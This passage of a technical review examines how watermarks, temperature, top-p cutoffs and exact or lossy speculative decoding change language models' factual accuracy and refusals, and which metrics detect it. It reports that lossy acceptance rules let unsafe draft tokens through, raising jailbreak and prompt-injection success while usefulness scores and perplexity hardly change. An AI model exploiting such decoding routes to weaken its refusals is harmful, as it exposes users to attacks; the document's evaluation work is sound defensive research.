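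Choosing the best of four watermarked answers with a reward model restored truthfulness to at least the unwatermarked level, but choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity did not improve it. Similarly, in the benzodiazepine example, when one of two answers is true, it has the lower perplexity only 50.5% of the time, assuming as before that the mean loss otherwise varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats.

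### Errors when the facts are in the prompt

A model may answer a TruthfulQA question wrongly because it never learned the fact. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) largely ruled out this explanation in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* by putting the facts in the prompt. They gave three models Wikipedia passages and asked about numbers, dates, identifiers and other facts in them, then compared 1,000 pairs of watermarked and unwatermarked answers in each condition. They measured the share of answers that the watermark made wrong minus the share that it made right.

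All six watermarks tested lowered accuracy. Each was set strong enough for a detector to catch 90% of marked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones. At that strength, the loss on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 2.7 percentage points for a version of SynthID to 15.0 for SWEET, a variant of KGW that accounts for the model's uncertainty. KGW lowered accuracy by 12.9 points, and accuracy fell most on numbers and dates. The loss grew quickly with watermark strength, from 2.1 points at 50% detection to 22.3 at 98%.

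Ye and colleagues then combined KGW with methods for reducing factual errors, adjusting the watermark's strength each time to keep detection at 90%. DoLa compares the predictions of different layers of the network, while DeCoRe compares the model's predictions with and without the parts that retrieve information from the prompt. The researchers' own methods exempt factual words from the watermark and strengthen the model's attention to the relevant facts in the prompt.

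| Decoder | Perplexity | Loss of factual accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 1.45 | 0 |
| KGW | 12.98 | 12.9 |
| KGW with DoLa | 2.84 | 9.6 |
| KGW with DeCoRe | 6.74 | 3.2 |
| KGW, factual words exempt | 6.20 | 2.4 |
| KGW, factual words exempt and attention strengthened | 5.35 | 0.9 |

KGW alone raised perplexity ninefold, so an evaluator would have noticed a problem. But an evaluator who used perplexity to choose a repair would have picked DoLa, which reversed most of the rise in perplexity but only a quarter of the loss in factual accuracy. The most accurate repair had nearly twice DoLa's perplexity.

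Exempting factual words from the watermark cut the loss from 12.9 points to 2.4, so most of the damage came from watermarking those words directly. The rest came from earlier changes in wording. In the researchers' example, the watermark replaces "meeting" with "session", which is harmless, but the model then pays less attention to the date in the prompt and writes "May 21" instead of "May 12". Their measurements fit this explanation, since attention to the relevant facts fell as the watermark in the preceding text became stronger, even when the factual word itself was not watermarked. Beyond about 70 tokens, these indirect errors outnumbered the direct ones.

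### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Multiple-choice tests can miss such errors, because a model can reach the right answer through a false explanation. Rieff and colleagues therefore checked the explanations as well as the answers. They tested five watermarks on 11 language models, which answered 2,000 questions from US medical licensing exams, and on 7 vision-language models, which answered 2,000 questions about scans, slides and other medical images.

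A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked the answers for invented terms, misused real terms, contradictions and other defects, without access to the correct letter or to whether the answer had a watermark. To validate the judge, a physician annotated 650 samples without knowing which model or watermark had produced them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.75 for invented terms but only 0.42 for misused terms, so the counts of misused terms are less certain.

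The table shows some of the results for SynthID, at the weakest setting that let a detector catch at least 99% of marked texts.

| Model | Watermark | Accuracy | Right letter, flawed reasoning | Invented entities per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | None | 81.4% | 11.4% | 0.3 |
| Phi-4-14B | SynthID | 78.2% | 26.3% | 6.9 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | None | 73.6% | 12.9% | 0.0 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | SynthID | 62.2% | 27.5% | 13.6 |
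| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 91.8% | 8.1% | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | SynthID | 90.9% | 9.3% | 0.3 |
| Lingshu-7B (with images) | None | 23.9% | 13.7% | 1.5 |
| Lingshu-7B (with images) | SynthID | 21.8% | 19.2% | 40.7 |

Phi-4 lost only 3.2 points of accuracy, but its rate of right answers with flawed reasoning more than doubled. Lingshu-7B, a medical model, lost 2.1 points and produced 39.2 more invented entities per 100 questions. Its stable accuracy offers little reassurance, because guessing alone would score 20% on the five-option image questions. The watermarked answers included invented terms that a reader without medical training could easily miss, such as "pentaprazole", which resembles the stomach drug pantoprazole, and "naftifloxacin", an antibiotic that doesn't exist.

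These results come from the distorting version of SynthID. Its usual configuration fell short of 99% detection. On Phi-4, the rate of confident errors stayed near 13.7% at settings with 48% to 84% detection, then rose to 25.0% at 99% detection. KGW's errors rose more gradually. An operator who tested SynthID at a moderate strength and then increased it could see a sudden rise in confident errors.

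In up to about 40% of the pairs where the watermarked and unwatermarked answers were both correct, the two explanations made mutually exclusive diagnostic claims. But two ordinary samples from the same model can also disagree, and the researchers don't report how often they do. On MedGemma-4B, the rate was nearly the same with SynthID (36.0%) as with DipMark (35.0%), which did the least damage overall, so ordinary sampling may account for much of the disagreement.

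The researchers also tested whether a watermark does most harm where a model commits to an interpretation. They started Qwen-3-VL-32B's answers with a short clinical observation and applied the watermark from the next token on, using many different keys. On a question about a child's kidney disease, a misleading observation lowered accuracy only from 64.0% to 60.7% without a watermark, because the model usually dismissed it. With the same observation and a watermark, accuracy was 43.5%. On another question, a helpful observation raised accuracy from 35.3% to 53.3% without a watermark, but accuracy was only 38.0% with the observation and KGW. The experiment covers three hand-picked questions and has no watermarked runs without the added observation, so it can't separate the harm done where the model commits to an interpretation from the watermark's general effect on those questions.

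In reasoning models, a watermark's effect depends on which part of the output carries it. A strong KGW watermark on both the reasoning and the final answer lowered Qwen-3.5-27B's accuracy from 94.6% to 77.1%, while the same watermark on the final answer alone left accuracy at 94.1%. Across four reasoning models, watermarking both parts made outputs 36% to 69% longer, partly because the models kept rechecking facts they had already established.

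An earlier study, *Factuality Beyond Coherence* (Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues, 2025), also reported that watermarks substantially reduce factual accuracy in medical text. Rieff and colleagues consider its findings unreliable because it cut answers off at 25 tokens, didn't use the models' normal chat format and had no paired unwatermarked answers for comparison.

### Perplexity can signal a change but not the harm

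Rieff and colleagues found that perplexity rose under every watermark, but the size of the rise was a poor guide to how much accuracy a model lost. Under KGW, Gemma-3-12B's perplexity clearly rose and its accuracy didn't fall. Under another watermark, called PPL, UltraMedical-70B's perplexity rose only moderately, but it lost far more accuracy. The paper gives three different figures for that loss, about 17, 31 and 40 points, and even the smallest would be a serious failure. This evidence is a contrast between models, not a correlation coefficient.

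PPL is especially relevant because it controls perplexity directly. It chooses each token so that the expected loss, averaged over the watermark's pseudorandom scores, exceeds the model's normal expected loss by a fixed budget, ε. With ε = 0.2 nats, which raises perplexity by about 22%, UltraMedical's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 70.0%. With ε = 0, which doesn't raise the expected loss at any position, accuracy still fell to 80.2%, a drop of more than five standard errors on 2,000 questions.

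This is possible because very different distributions can have the same expected loss. A decoder that picks the most probable token more often can also pick very improbable ones more often and keep the same average loss. That may be why PPL produced 97.8 more misspelled medical terms per 100 questions on UltraMedical at the 99% detection setting. Gemma-3-12B was less fragile, and its accuracy did not change at ε = 0.

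### Does less randomness make answers truer?

If the right word is usually the most probable one, cutting off the less probable words should reduce errors. In 2022, Nayeon Lee and colleagues built a decoder on this idea, called factual-nucleus sampling. It begins each sentence with an ordinary top-p cutoff and tightens it with every token:

$$p_t = \max(\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1})$$

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how fast the cutoff falls, and ω is its lowest value. With p and λ both at 0.9 and ω at 0.3, the cutoff reaches 0.35 by the tenth token. The start of a sentence can vary freely, but later words have to be true of the subject the sentence already introduced. On the models of the time, which continued text instead of answering questions, the method produced fewer factual errors than ordinary nucleus sampling and less repetition than greedy decoding.

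In the benzodiazepine example, a top-p of 0.9 would keep both words, and the cutoff would have to fall to about 0.66 to remove "duration". As with refusals, the cutoff favours whichever option is already more probable, so if the model gave the wrong word the higher probability, the error would become certain.

Changing the temperature can leave average accuracy unchanged. Suppose that a model, sampled at T = 1, answers 50 questions correctly 80% of the time and another 50 correctly 20% of the time, with a single wrong alternative for each. Greedy decoding gets the first 50 right every time and the others wrong every time, so average accuracy is 50% under both settings. But an evaluator who tested only the questions that greedy decoding got right would see accuracy fall from 100% to 80% at T = 1.

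Recent studies disagree about whether raising the temperature makes answers less accurate, and their choice of questions may explain much of the disagreement. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) found that accuracy fell as temperature rose on every model and dataset, in some cases by more than 60% on small models. It tested only questions that the models had already answered correctly, so accuracy could hardly rise. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used all of its 1,094 questions and compared T = 0 with T = 1 on four recent models. The share of answers with complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point on each model, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

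Other measurements also show small effects over this range. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores for agreement with the supplied text changed by no more than 0.02 between T = 0 and T = 1, although Falcon-7B's fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite personal documents and found slightly fewer errors at higher temperatures, averaging 2.48 at T = 0 and 1.80 at T = 1. Its error counts imply only about 25 documents per setting, and the difference is less than one standard error.

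The largest study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), tested 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. The documents came from a database of invented facts, so a program could score the answers without a judge model. Accuracy was highest at a temperature of 0 in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. For the shortest documents, the median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was only about 2 percentage points.

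Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer was a fabrication. One of the three higher temperatures had the lowest fabrication rate in 53% of combinations, and Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase fabrication for most models. But if temperature made no difference, one of the three higher settings would have the lowest rate in about 75% of combinations, and T = 0 would have it in about 25%. T = 0 had the lowest rate in 47%, which is mild evidence in its favour.

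On long documents, models were more likely to get stuck generating text without end under greedy decoding (T = 0). For some models, this happened up to 48 times as often as at T = 1.0. Repetitive loops have very low perplexity, so an operator who lowered the temperature to reduce factual errors could see perplexity improve as more answers failed to finish.

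## Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding is meant to produce the same text faster, whereas a higher temperature or a watermark changes the text. The exact form can't change refusals or truthfulness except through rounding errors and bugs, but lossy versions have made jailbreaks much more successful in tests.

### The exact algorithm

A large model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to produce one, because moving its weights through memory takes up most of that time. Speculative decoding, which two research groups published independently in 2023, therefore leaves most of the writing to a small draft model. Write p for the draft model's distribution and q for the target model's. As Zhang and colleagues set it out, each round has five steps:

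1. The draft model writes k tokens, sampling each from p.
2. The target model reads all k tokens in one pass and computes q at every position.
3. Going from left to right, the decoder accepts each token x with probability $\min\{1,\, q(x)/p(x)\}$.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rejected token and everything after it, and draws a replacement from the positive part of q − p, rescaled to add up to 1.
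5. If it accepts all k tokens, it draws one more from q.

In the two-token example, the target model opens with "I" 98% of the time and "Sure" 2% of the time. The draft model is much less safe and proposes "I" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40%. The decoder accepts every "I", for a probability of 0.60. It accepts "Sure" with probability 0.02/0.40, or 5%, for a probability of 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. It rejects the proposed token with the remaining probability of 0.38. The positive part of q − p is 0.38 for "I" and zero for "Sure", so every replacement is "I". The total probability of "I" is therefore 0.60 + 0.38 = 0.98, exactly as in the target model.

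This works for any pair of probabilities. Let s be the target's probability of "Sure" and d the draft's. If d is larger, "Sure" gets through with probability d × s/d = s, and every replacement is "I". If d is smaller, the decoder accepts every "Sure" and rejects "I" with probability

$$(1-d)\left(1 - \frac{1-s}{1-d}\right) = s - d$$

Each rejected "I" becomes "Sure", so the total probability of "Sure" is d + (s − d) = s. With a full vocabulary, a token gets min(p, q) from accepted proposals and max(0, q − p) from replacements, which add up to q.

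The same argument applies at each later position, given the text so far, so whole replies also follow the target's distribution. Even a draft model that always proposed "Sure" would leave compliance at 2% and only slow the system down. The distribution q includes the temperature and any top-p cutoff, so speculative decoding reproduces the effects of those settings, including any drop in refusals. Unlike a distortion-free watermark, it uses fresh random numbers for every reply, so there is no fixed key to skew the results.

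### What can still go wrong

As in Larsen's tests, rounding differences can change even greedy output, typically where two tokens are nearly tied. vLLM's documentation page *Speculative Decoding* lists numerical precision and batch size as reasons why outputs may differ with and without the feature. Bugs have also corrupted text in some programs that serve several requests at once, because the programs tracked token positions incorrectly when the number of accepted tokens differed between requests.

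In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether any of this affects safety in practice. The core experiment used three pairs of small models: Llama-3.2-3B with a 1B draft, Qwen2.5-3B with a 1.5B draft, and Qwen2.5-1.5B with a 0.5B draft. The larger target models answered 953 prompts with and without speculative decoding. About half of the prompts tested safety, using harmful requests, jailbreaks, questions about social bias, and TruthfulQA. The rest tested knowledge and science. The core experiment produced 16,783 samples, including the baseline runs and a sweep over the number of drafted tokens.

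At temperature zero, the exact method should reproduce the target model's text, so Kadadekar could compare outputs byte by byte. Under strict acceptance, the exact rule, 2,592 of 2,859 outputs (90.66%) were identical. Kadadekar attributes the differences in the other 267 to rounding, and only ten of them changed a safety label. Even if all ten had changed in the same direction, the overall rate on the 1,404 safety comparisons would have changed by 0.7 percentage points. Refusal rates on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, were the same with and without speculative decoding for all three pairs.

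Kadadekar then tried to make the draft model as harmful as possible by training it on 12,800 pairs of human-ranked answers with the rankings reversed, so that it learned to prefer the worse answer. On its own, this 1B model refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the ordinary version. With it as the draft, the unmodified 3B target produced 4,006 outputs that were byte-identical to those it produced with the ordinary draft.

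The perfect match is slightly odd, because a different draft model should divide the text at different places, and numerical rounding differences had changed 9% of outputs when speculative decoding was switched on. Perhaps the checking pass rounds numbers the same way whatever the draft model proposes. A much lower acceptance rate with the harmful draft model would help confirm that the server was using it.

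Changing the number format changed the text far more. Switching from 16-bit floating point to bfloat16, a less precise format, altered somewhere between a third and two thirds of outputs (Kadadekar is inconsistent about whether the percentages count changed or unchanged ones), but no safety rate moved by more than 2.7 points.

The study's smallest detectable effect was 7.4 to 8.3 percentage points per model pair, so it could easily miss a real five-point drop in refusals on similar prompts. For the exact rule, the nearly identical text is much stronger evidence than the rates. The matched targets had at most 3 billion parameters. Kadadekar also ran a 70-billion-parameter target, which refused 84% of the AdvBench requests, but never ran it without speculative decoding, so there is no baseline for comparison.

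Tests at temperature zero also miss part of the algorithm, because the acceptance step then only checks whether the proposed token is the target model's top choice. A bug in the random acceptance test or the replacement draw would appear only at higher temperatures. The proof covers those temperatures, but a particular program may not implement the algorithm correctly.

### How lossy rules let draft tokens through

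In the two-token example, the exact rule accepts 62% of proposals, and no rule that preserves the target's distribution could accept more. Lossy rules accept some of the proposals that the exact rule rejects. *DIVERSED* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between rejecting fewer tokens and staying close to the target's distribution.

One of the six rules that Zhang and colleagues tested, LossySD, adds a constant ε to the acceptance probability:

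$$\alpha(x) = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + \varepsilon\right\}$$

With ε = 0.2, the decoder accepts "Sure" 25% of the time instead of 5%. Compliance rises from 2% to 10% (0.40 × 0.25), while the share of accepted proposals rises only from 62% to 70%. The extra compliance is ε times the draft's probability of "Sure", so a less safe draft causes a larger increase.

Another rule, MARS, compares the target's two highest logits. It accepts a draft token if it is the target's top token, or if it is the runner-up and the ratio of the second logit to the first exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it outputs the top token. This ratio depends on the size of the logits as well as the gap between them, so MARS can accept a runner-up that is far less likely than the top token. A gap of 3.89, which gives odds of 49 to 1, produces a ratio of 0.81 if the top logit is 20 and 0.94 if it is 60. With a threshold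 of 0.9, MARS would reject the runner-up "Sure" in the first case and accept it in the second, although the probabilities are identical.

Both rules can do damage even at temperature zero. MARS can accept a runner-up token, and LossySD has probability ε of accepting a token that the target model would never choose.

Small differences in a formula can matter a great deal for refusals. Zhang and colleagues credit LossySD to one of the 2023 papers that introduced speculative decoding. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) credits the same paper with a different rule, which multiplies the acceptance ratio instead of adding to it:

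$$\alpha(x) = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{q(x)}{\ell\,p(x)}\right\}, \qquad 0 < \ell \le 1$$

Under this rule, when the draft assigns a token a higher probability than the target does, the token's output probability is at most 1/ℓ times its target probability. With ℓ = 0.5, compliance in the example is at most 4%, however harmful the draft. The table compares the original draft with one that proposes "Sure" 98% of the time.

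| Rule | Proposals accepted, original draft | Compliance, original draft | Compliance, harmful draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 62% | 2% | 2% |
| Multiply by 1/ℓ, ℓ = 0.5 | 64% | 4% | 4% |
| Add ε, ε = 0.2 | 70% | 10% | 22% |
| Accept everything | 100% | 40% | 98% |

There is some evidence that the cap works on ordinary tasks. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* tested the cap separately from the rest of the rule on programming problems. With the cap alone, the success rate stayed at 75% to 76% at every setting, compared with 50% to 66% for a version without it, though the version without it accepted more tokens per step. Nobody seems to have tested whether the cap protects refusals, though the arithmetic suggests that it should.

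Perplexity would again barely move. When LossySD raises compliance from 2% to 10%, the perplexity of a 200-token reply rises from 8 to 8.01.

### Jailbreaks rise faster than mathematics falls

Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests at temperature zero on Qwen3-8B with a 0.6B draft model and Llama-3.1-8B with a 1B draft model. They tried each of the six rules at settings from strict to permissive and averaged the results. They tested safety with their set of 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 prompt injections. They tested usefulness with HumanEval, which has 164 Python programming problems, and 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

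They report how much of the target's advantage over the draft survives:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{x - x_{\text{draft}}}{x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{draft}}}$$

Here x is the score under speculative decoding, and higher scores are always better. A retention of 1 matches the target model's score, and 0 matches the draft model's. For the Qwen pair, retention under the lossy rules averaged 0.744 on the two safety tests and 0.905 on the two usefulness tests. For the Llama pair, the averages were 0.719 and 0.866.

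Retention is a convenient scale but a hard one to picture. On the jailbreak prompts, the Qwen target resisted 89.5% of attacks and the draft 19.5%. The average retention on this test was 0.782, which gives 0.195 + 0.782 × 0.700 = 0.742, so about 26% of attacks succeeded, up from 10.5%. On GSM8K, a retention of 0.932 lowers accuracy from 93% to about 90%. Converting all the averages in this way gives the following scores:

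| Test | Model pair | Target alone | Exact rule | Lossy rules, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak success | Qwen | 10.5% | 9.2% | 25.8% |
| Jailbreak success | Llama | 8.5% | 15.9% | 34.3% |
| Injection success | Qwen | 18.0% | 24.7% | 41.7% |
| Injection success | Llama | 17.0% | 18.3% | 35.9% |
| HumanEval solved | Qwen | 85.4% | 83.0% | 79.6% |
| HumanEval solved | Llama | 70.1% | 68.3% | 65.0% |
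| GSM8K solved | Qwen | 93.0% | 93.0% | 90.1% |
| GSM8K solved | Llama | 82.0% | 81.0% | 78.5% |

The exact rule's results show roughly how noisy the tests are, because its retention should be 1 on every test, apart from rounding, but ranged from 0.909 to 1.019. Its raw scores differed from those of the target alone by up to 7.4 points on the safety tests and 2.4 on the usefulness tests. Compared with the exact rule, the lossy rules raised attack success by 17 to 18 points in all four safety comparisons and lowered usefulness scores by only 2.5 to 3.4 points. The rise in attack success is therefore well outside the noise, but an evaluator could easily mistake the loss of usefulness for noise.

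Safety also fell earlier than programming and math performance as Zhang and colleagues made the rules more permissive. Retention on the safety tests often began to drop once the decoder accepted about 30% of draft tokens, but for several rules, HumanEval and GSM8K scores stayed close to the baseline until about 70%. An operator who loosened the rule until the HumanEval score changed would have reduced safety well before that point.

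The speed measurements make the trade-off look even worse. For the Qwen pair, the exact rule made GSM8K answers 1.81 times as fast as ordinary decoding, and the lossy rules averaged 1.82. On the jailbreak prompts, the speedup rose from 1.05 times with the exact rule to 1.54 with the lossy rules. The exact rule gains little there because the draft model would comply where the target would refuse, so the rule rejects most of the draft's proposals. The lossy rules are faster because they accept those proposals.

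*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) found a similar pattern with a small model that was safer than the large one. The two models agreed less on harmful prompts than on mathematics, especially at the start of the reply. When agreement is low, their system gives more weight to the safer model.

The averages hide large differences between rules. With Qwen, MARS kept jailbreak success at about 11%, but was only 1.13 times as fast as ordinary decoding on those prompts. SpecCascade, which decides at each position whether to rely on the draft, was 1.60 times as fast and let about 41% of attacks succeed. FSD, which accepts a token when the two models' distributions are similar enough, looked like a good compromise on Qwen, with 16% success at the same speed. On Llama, however, 40% of attacks succeeded, so a safety result for one pair of models can't be assumed to hold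 for another.

### Are the usefulness tests too easy?

One reason to doubt the contrast is that GSM8K is easy for current models. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* found that one lossy rule lost 0.38 points of accuracy against an appropriate exact baseline on GSM8K, but 6.67 on AIME, a much harder mathematics competition.

In *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found larger losses. They tested five lossy rules on 12 pairs of models at a temperature of 1.0. Accuracy fell by at least two points in 198 of 300 comparisons. In one of the worst cases, a rule cut a reasoning model's score on a programming test from 58% to 2%. The rules also made answers 1.54 times as long on average, mostly by prolonging the models' reasoning, and the extra length cancelled much of the gain in speed.

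So lossy rules sometimes make a model less useful, and harder tests would catch some rules that pass GSM8K. Answer length would also be an easily measured warning sign. But neither test would show how many refusals a rule removes, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that an operator could find a setting that looks fine on common benchmarks and still doubles the success rate of attacks.

### Why the two studies differ

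Kadadekar found no safety change and Zhang and colleagues found a large one, even though both worked mainly at temperature zero. Most of the difference comes from the acceptance rule. Kadadekar's harmful draft model refused even less often than the draft models in the other study, but it had no effect because the exact rule discards every token that isn't the target model's first choice.

Kadadekar also tested a second setting, described as "typical acceptance", and again found no significant change. This result is weak evidence about lossy rules because, as Kadadekar notes, the setting behaves almost exactly like the strict one at temperature zero. The setting may not be lossy at any temperature, since Wang and colleagues report that vLLM, the program Kadadekar used, offers no relaxed rule. They had to modify a later version of vLLM to test their own relaxed rule.

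The choice of models also matters. Kadadekar's ordinary 1B draft refused 93% of harmful requests on its own, so even a lossy rule might have done little damage on plain requests. The Qwen draft in the other study resisted only 19.5% of jailbreaks.

The prompts may explain why even the exact rule was less stable for Zhang and colleagues. Jailbreaks and injections can leave a model close to a tie between refusing and complying, where a rounding error can change the outcome. Batching may also have contributed, since their system processed 32 requests at a time, while Kadadekar's seems to have handled them one by one. Still, the Llama target's jailbreak success rate rose from 8.5% to 15.9% under a rule that should have changed almost nothing. The increase is about 15 extra successes in 200 prompts, which seems a lot for rounding alone. Judge model errors or a software fault could have contributed.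 Comparing the texts byte by byte, as Kadadekar did, would help to separate these causes.

### Checking the first tokens strictly

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SecureSD, applies the exact rule to the first L tokens of a reply and the lossy rule to the rest. They based this design on their bound on how far a score can drift. On the safety tests, the lossy rules departed furthest from the target model in the opening tokens, where sensitivity was also highest. Switching gradually from the exact rule to the lossy one was slower than switching abruptly and worked no better.

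The table shows attack success, converted from retention and averaged over the six lossy rules.

| Test | Model pair | Lossy throughout | First token exact | First 4 tokens exact | Exact throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Qwen | 25.8% | 6.9% | 6.0% | 9.2% |
| Jailbreak | Llama | 34.3% | 30.9% | 8.3% | 15.9% |
| Injection | Qwen | 41.7% | 32.7% | 24.9% | 24.7% |
| Injection | Llama | 35.9% | 28.2% | 25.1% | 18.3% |

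For Qwen, strictly checking one token was enough to reverse the safety loss on jailbreaks. Llama needed four because its draft and target models kept diverging for several tokens. Results below the exact rule's own rate are probably noise. Strictly checking four tokens had almost no effect on speed, and the gains on jailbreaks were about the same at temperatures from 0 to 1.0.

The remedy was less complete in other tests. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama target and one strict token, average retention on jailbreaks rose only from 0.571 to 0.690. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen target, it rose from 0.727 to 0.973, but the speedup on those prompts fell from 1.99 to 1.75 times. On AgentDojo, where a model carries out longer tasks while reading material that contains injected instructions, retention rose from 0.696 to 0.808. The absolute gain was small. The Qwen target itself completed only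 26.4% of these tasks, and the remedy raised the average under lossy decoding from about 21% to 23%.

Harm can also begin later in a reply. Zhang and colleagues tested 200 prompts where this happens, applying the exact rule to the first 12 tokens. Attack success on Qwen fell from 58.5% to 39.5%, close to the 37.5% for the target model alone. They suggest that a safe opening makes the draft and target models' predictions differ more when the draft later turns towards harm, so the lossy rule rejects more of the draft's tokens.

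They recommend testing several values of L on a small set of prompts, or using a fairly large value, up to 8, when no such set is available. This seems an easy precaution for models whose refusals depend on the opening.

An early strict check should help much less with errors that can occur anywhere in an answer. Strictly checking one token changed the Qwen pair's average HumanEval retention by only −0.008, so the lossy rules' programming losses remained. Zhang and colleagues didn't test truthfulness, but a wrong drug name or date late in a reply would also come after the strict check has ended.

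Reasoning models raise a different problem because they may decide whether to refuse after a long passage of thinking. NVIDIA's serving software already includes a lossy option for these models. According to NVIDIA's *Speculative Decoding*, it accepts a draft token during the thinking phase if the token is among the target's K most probable and its log-probability is within a set distance of the top token's. NVIDIA's *Pushing Latency Boundaries* explains that acceptance stays strict for the final answer. This protects the answer's opening words, but a lossy token could still change the reasoning that leads to them. If SecureSD counted from the start of the output, it would check the first words of the reasoning strictly and relax before the answer began. To protect refusals in a reasoning model, an operator would probably need the exact rule both where the model decides whether to refuse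 and where the answer begins.

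## Measuring how far the new decoder departs from the old

Perplexity, benchmark accuracy and refusal rate each describe one system on its own. An evaluator can also measure the distance between the systems before and after a decoding change by giving both the same inputs and comparing their answers or probabilities one by one. This can reveal lost refusals, but only if it is done on the right prompts and at the right tokens. A distance averaged over ordinary text misses them, as perplexity does.

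### Equal accuracy, different answers

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) recommend supplementing capability metrics, such as accuracy and perplexity, with distance metrics, such as the share of answers that switch between right and wrong. They studied compressed models, which save memory by storing the weights in fewer bits or removing some of them. When they compressed Yi-6B, a small chat model, to 8 bits, its accuracy on MMLU stayed exactly the same, but 3.62% of its answers switched, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right.

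The even split is surprising, because each question has three wrong options and only one right one. It arises because models choose wrong answers by smaller margins. Yi-6B's chosen option led the runner-up by 0.72 in probability when it was right and by 0.36 when it was wrong. Compression therefore changed only 2.8% of the right answers but 9.1% of the wrong ones, and about half of the changed wrong answers became right.

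Perplexity can hide changes in the same way, since a loss on one token can cancel a gain on another. Dutta and colleagues added random noise to a model's log-probabilities, and perplexity stayed at 5.70 while the KL divergence from the original rose from 0 to 5.67. The demonstration is somewhat artificial, since perplexity probably stayed constant only because they didn't rescale the noisy values into proper probabilities. Rescaling would have raised it.

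The argument also applies to decoding because a new decoder can make some prompts safer and others less safe. Chouldechova and colleagues found this when they varied the temperature, even though the average attack success rate barely moved. But a compressed model is supposed to behave exactly like the original, and only some new decoders are. Exact speculative decoding is, so any distance beyond rounding error is a fault. An operator who raises the temperature wants different text, so a large distance is no cause for concern on a request for a story, but it is where the model decides whether to refuse.

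### Three measures on the same example

Let p be the old decoder's distribution for the next token and q the new decoder's. The KL divergence and the total variation are

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

A token flip is a position where p and q have different most probable tokens.

In the running example, where doubling the temperature lowers the probability of "I" from 0.98 to 0.875 and raises that of "Sure" from 0.02 to 0.125, the total variation is 0.105. The KL divergence is

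$$0.98\,\ln\frac{0.98}{0.875} + 0.02\,\ln\frac{0.02}{0.125} = 0.111 - 0.037 = 0.074 \text{ nats}$$

Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any group of tokens, so a value of 0.105 means that the refusal openings can have lost at most 10.5 percentage points at this position. KL has no such direct interpretation, and it depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping p and q gives a KL of 0.130.

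Both numbers are large for a single token, but published distances are usually averages over a whole text. If the other 199 tokens don't change, the mean KL is 0.074/200, or 0.0004 nats. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured a median of 0.0009 for rounding weights to 8 bits, a mild form of compression. By this average, a decoder that makes harmful compliance six times as common would look like a smaller change than 8-bit rounding. If only 1% of the prompts are harmful, the mean falls to 0.000004. Total variation also shrinks, to 0.0005 on harmful prompts alone, so switching to it doesn't solve the problem.

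Including the prompt's tokens in the average lowers the measured distance further. A 300-token prompt would reduce the mean KL from 0.0004 to 0.00015. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that avoids this by scoring only the reply's tokens.

Counting token flips misses this change, because "I" is the most probable token under both decoders. Felicio proves that the most probable token can change only if the total variation at that position is at least half the top token's lead over the runner-up. Here the lead is 0.96, so a flip would require a total variation of at least 0.48. Temperature alone can't cause a flip, because dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves their order. A top-p cutoff can't cause one either, because it always keeps the top token.

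The table shows the distances at the first token for several changes from earlier sections. None of them causes a token flip.

| New decoder | Compliance (was 2%) | Total variation | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 2 | 12.5% | 0.105 | 0.074 |
| KGW watermark, "I" red and "Sure" green | 13.1% | 0.111 | 0.080 |
| KGW watermark, "I" green and "Sure" red | 0.3% | 0.017 | 0.023 |
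| Lossy speculative decoding, ε = 0.2 | 10% | 0.080 | 0.051 |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 0% | 0.020 | Infinite |

KL can't be computed for the last row, because the cutoff gives "Sure" a probability of zero and the formula divides by that probability. Total variation can still be computed. Nikolić and colleagues face a similar problem with KL when they compare only each model's most probable tokens, so they treat the log-probability of a missing token as −10. Doing the same here would give the last row a KL of 0.102, higher than the KL for doubling the temperature, even though the cutoff removes harmful compliance and the higher temperature multiplies it.

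### How distance relates to changed tokens

Felicio tested how well each distance predicts token flips, using 802 altered copies of 19 open models. The alterations included rounding the weights, deleting some of them, removing whole layers and adding random noise. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and compared their predictions at every position.

The share of positions with a token flip closely matched the mean total variation. The ratio of the two had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A mean total variation of 0.03 therefore means that the top token has changed at about 3% of positions. The share of flips also grew roughly with the square root of KL, but the multiplier varied fourfold, from 0.13 to 0.57, across combinations of model and text, so KL had no fixed conversion to flips.

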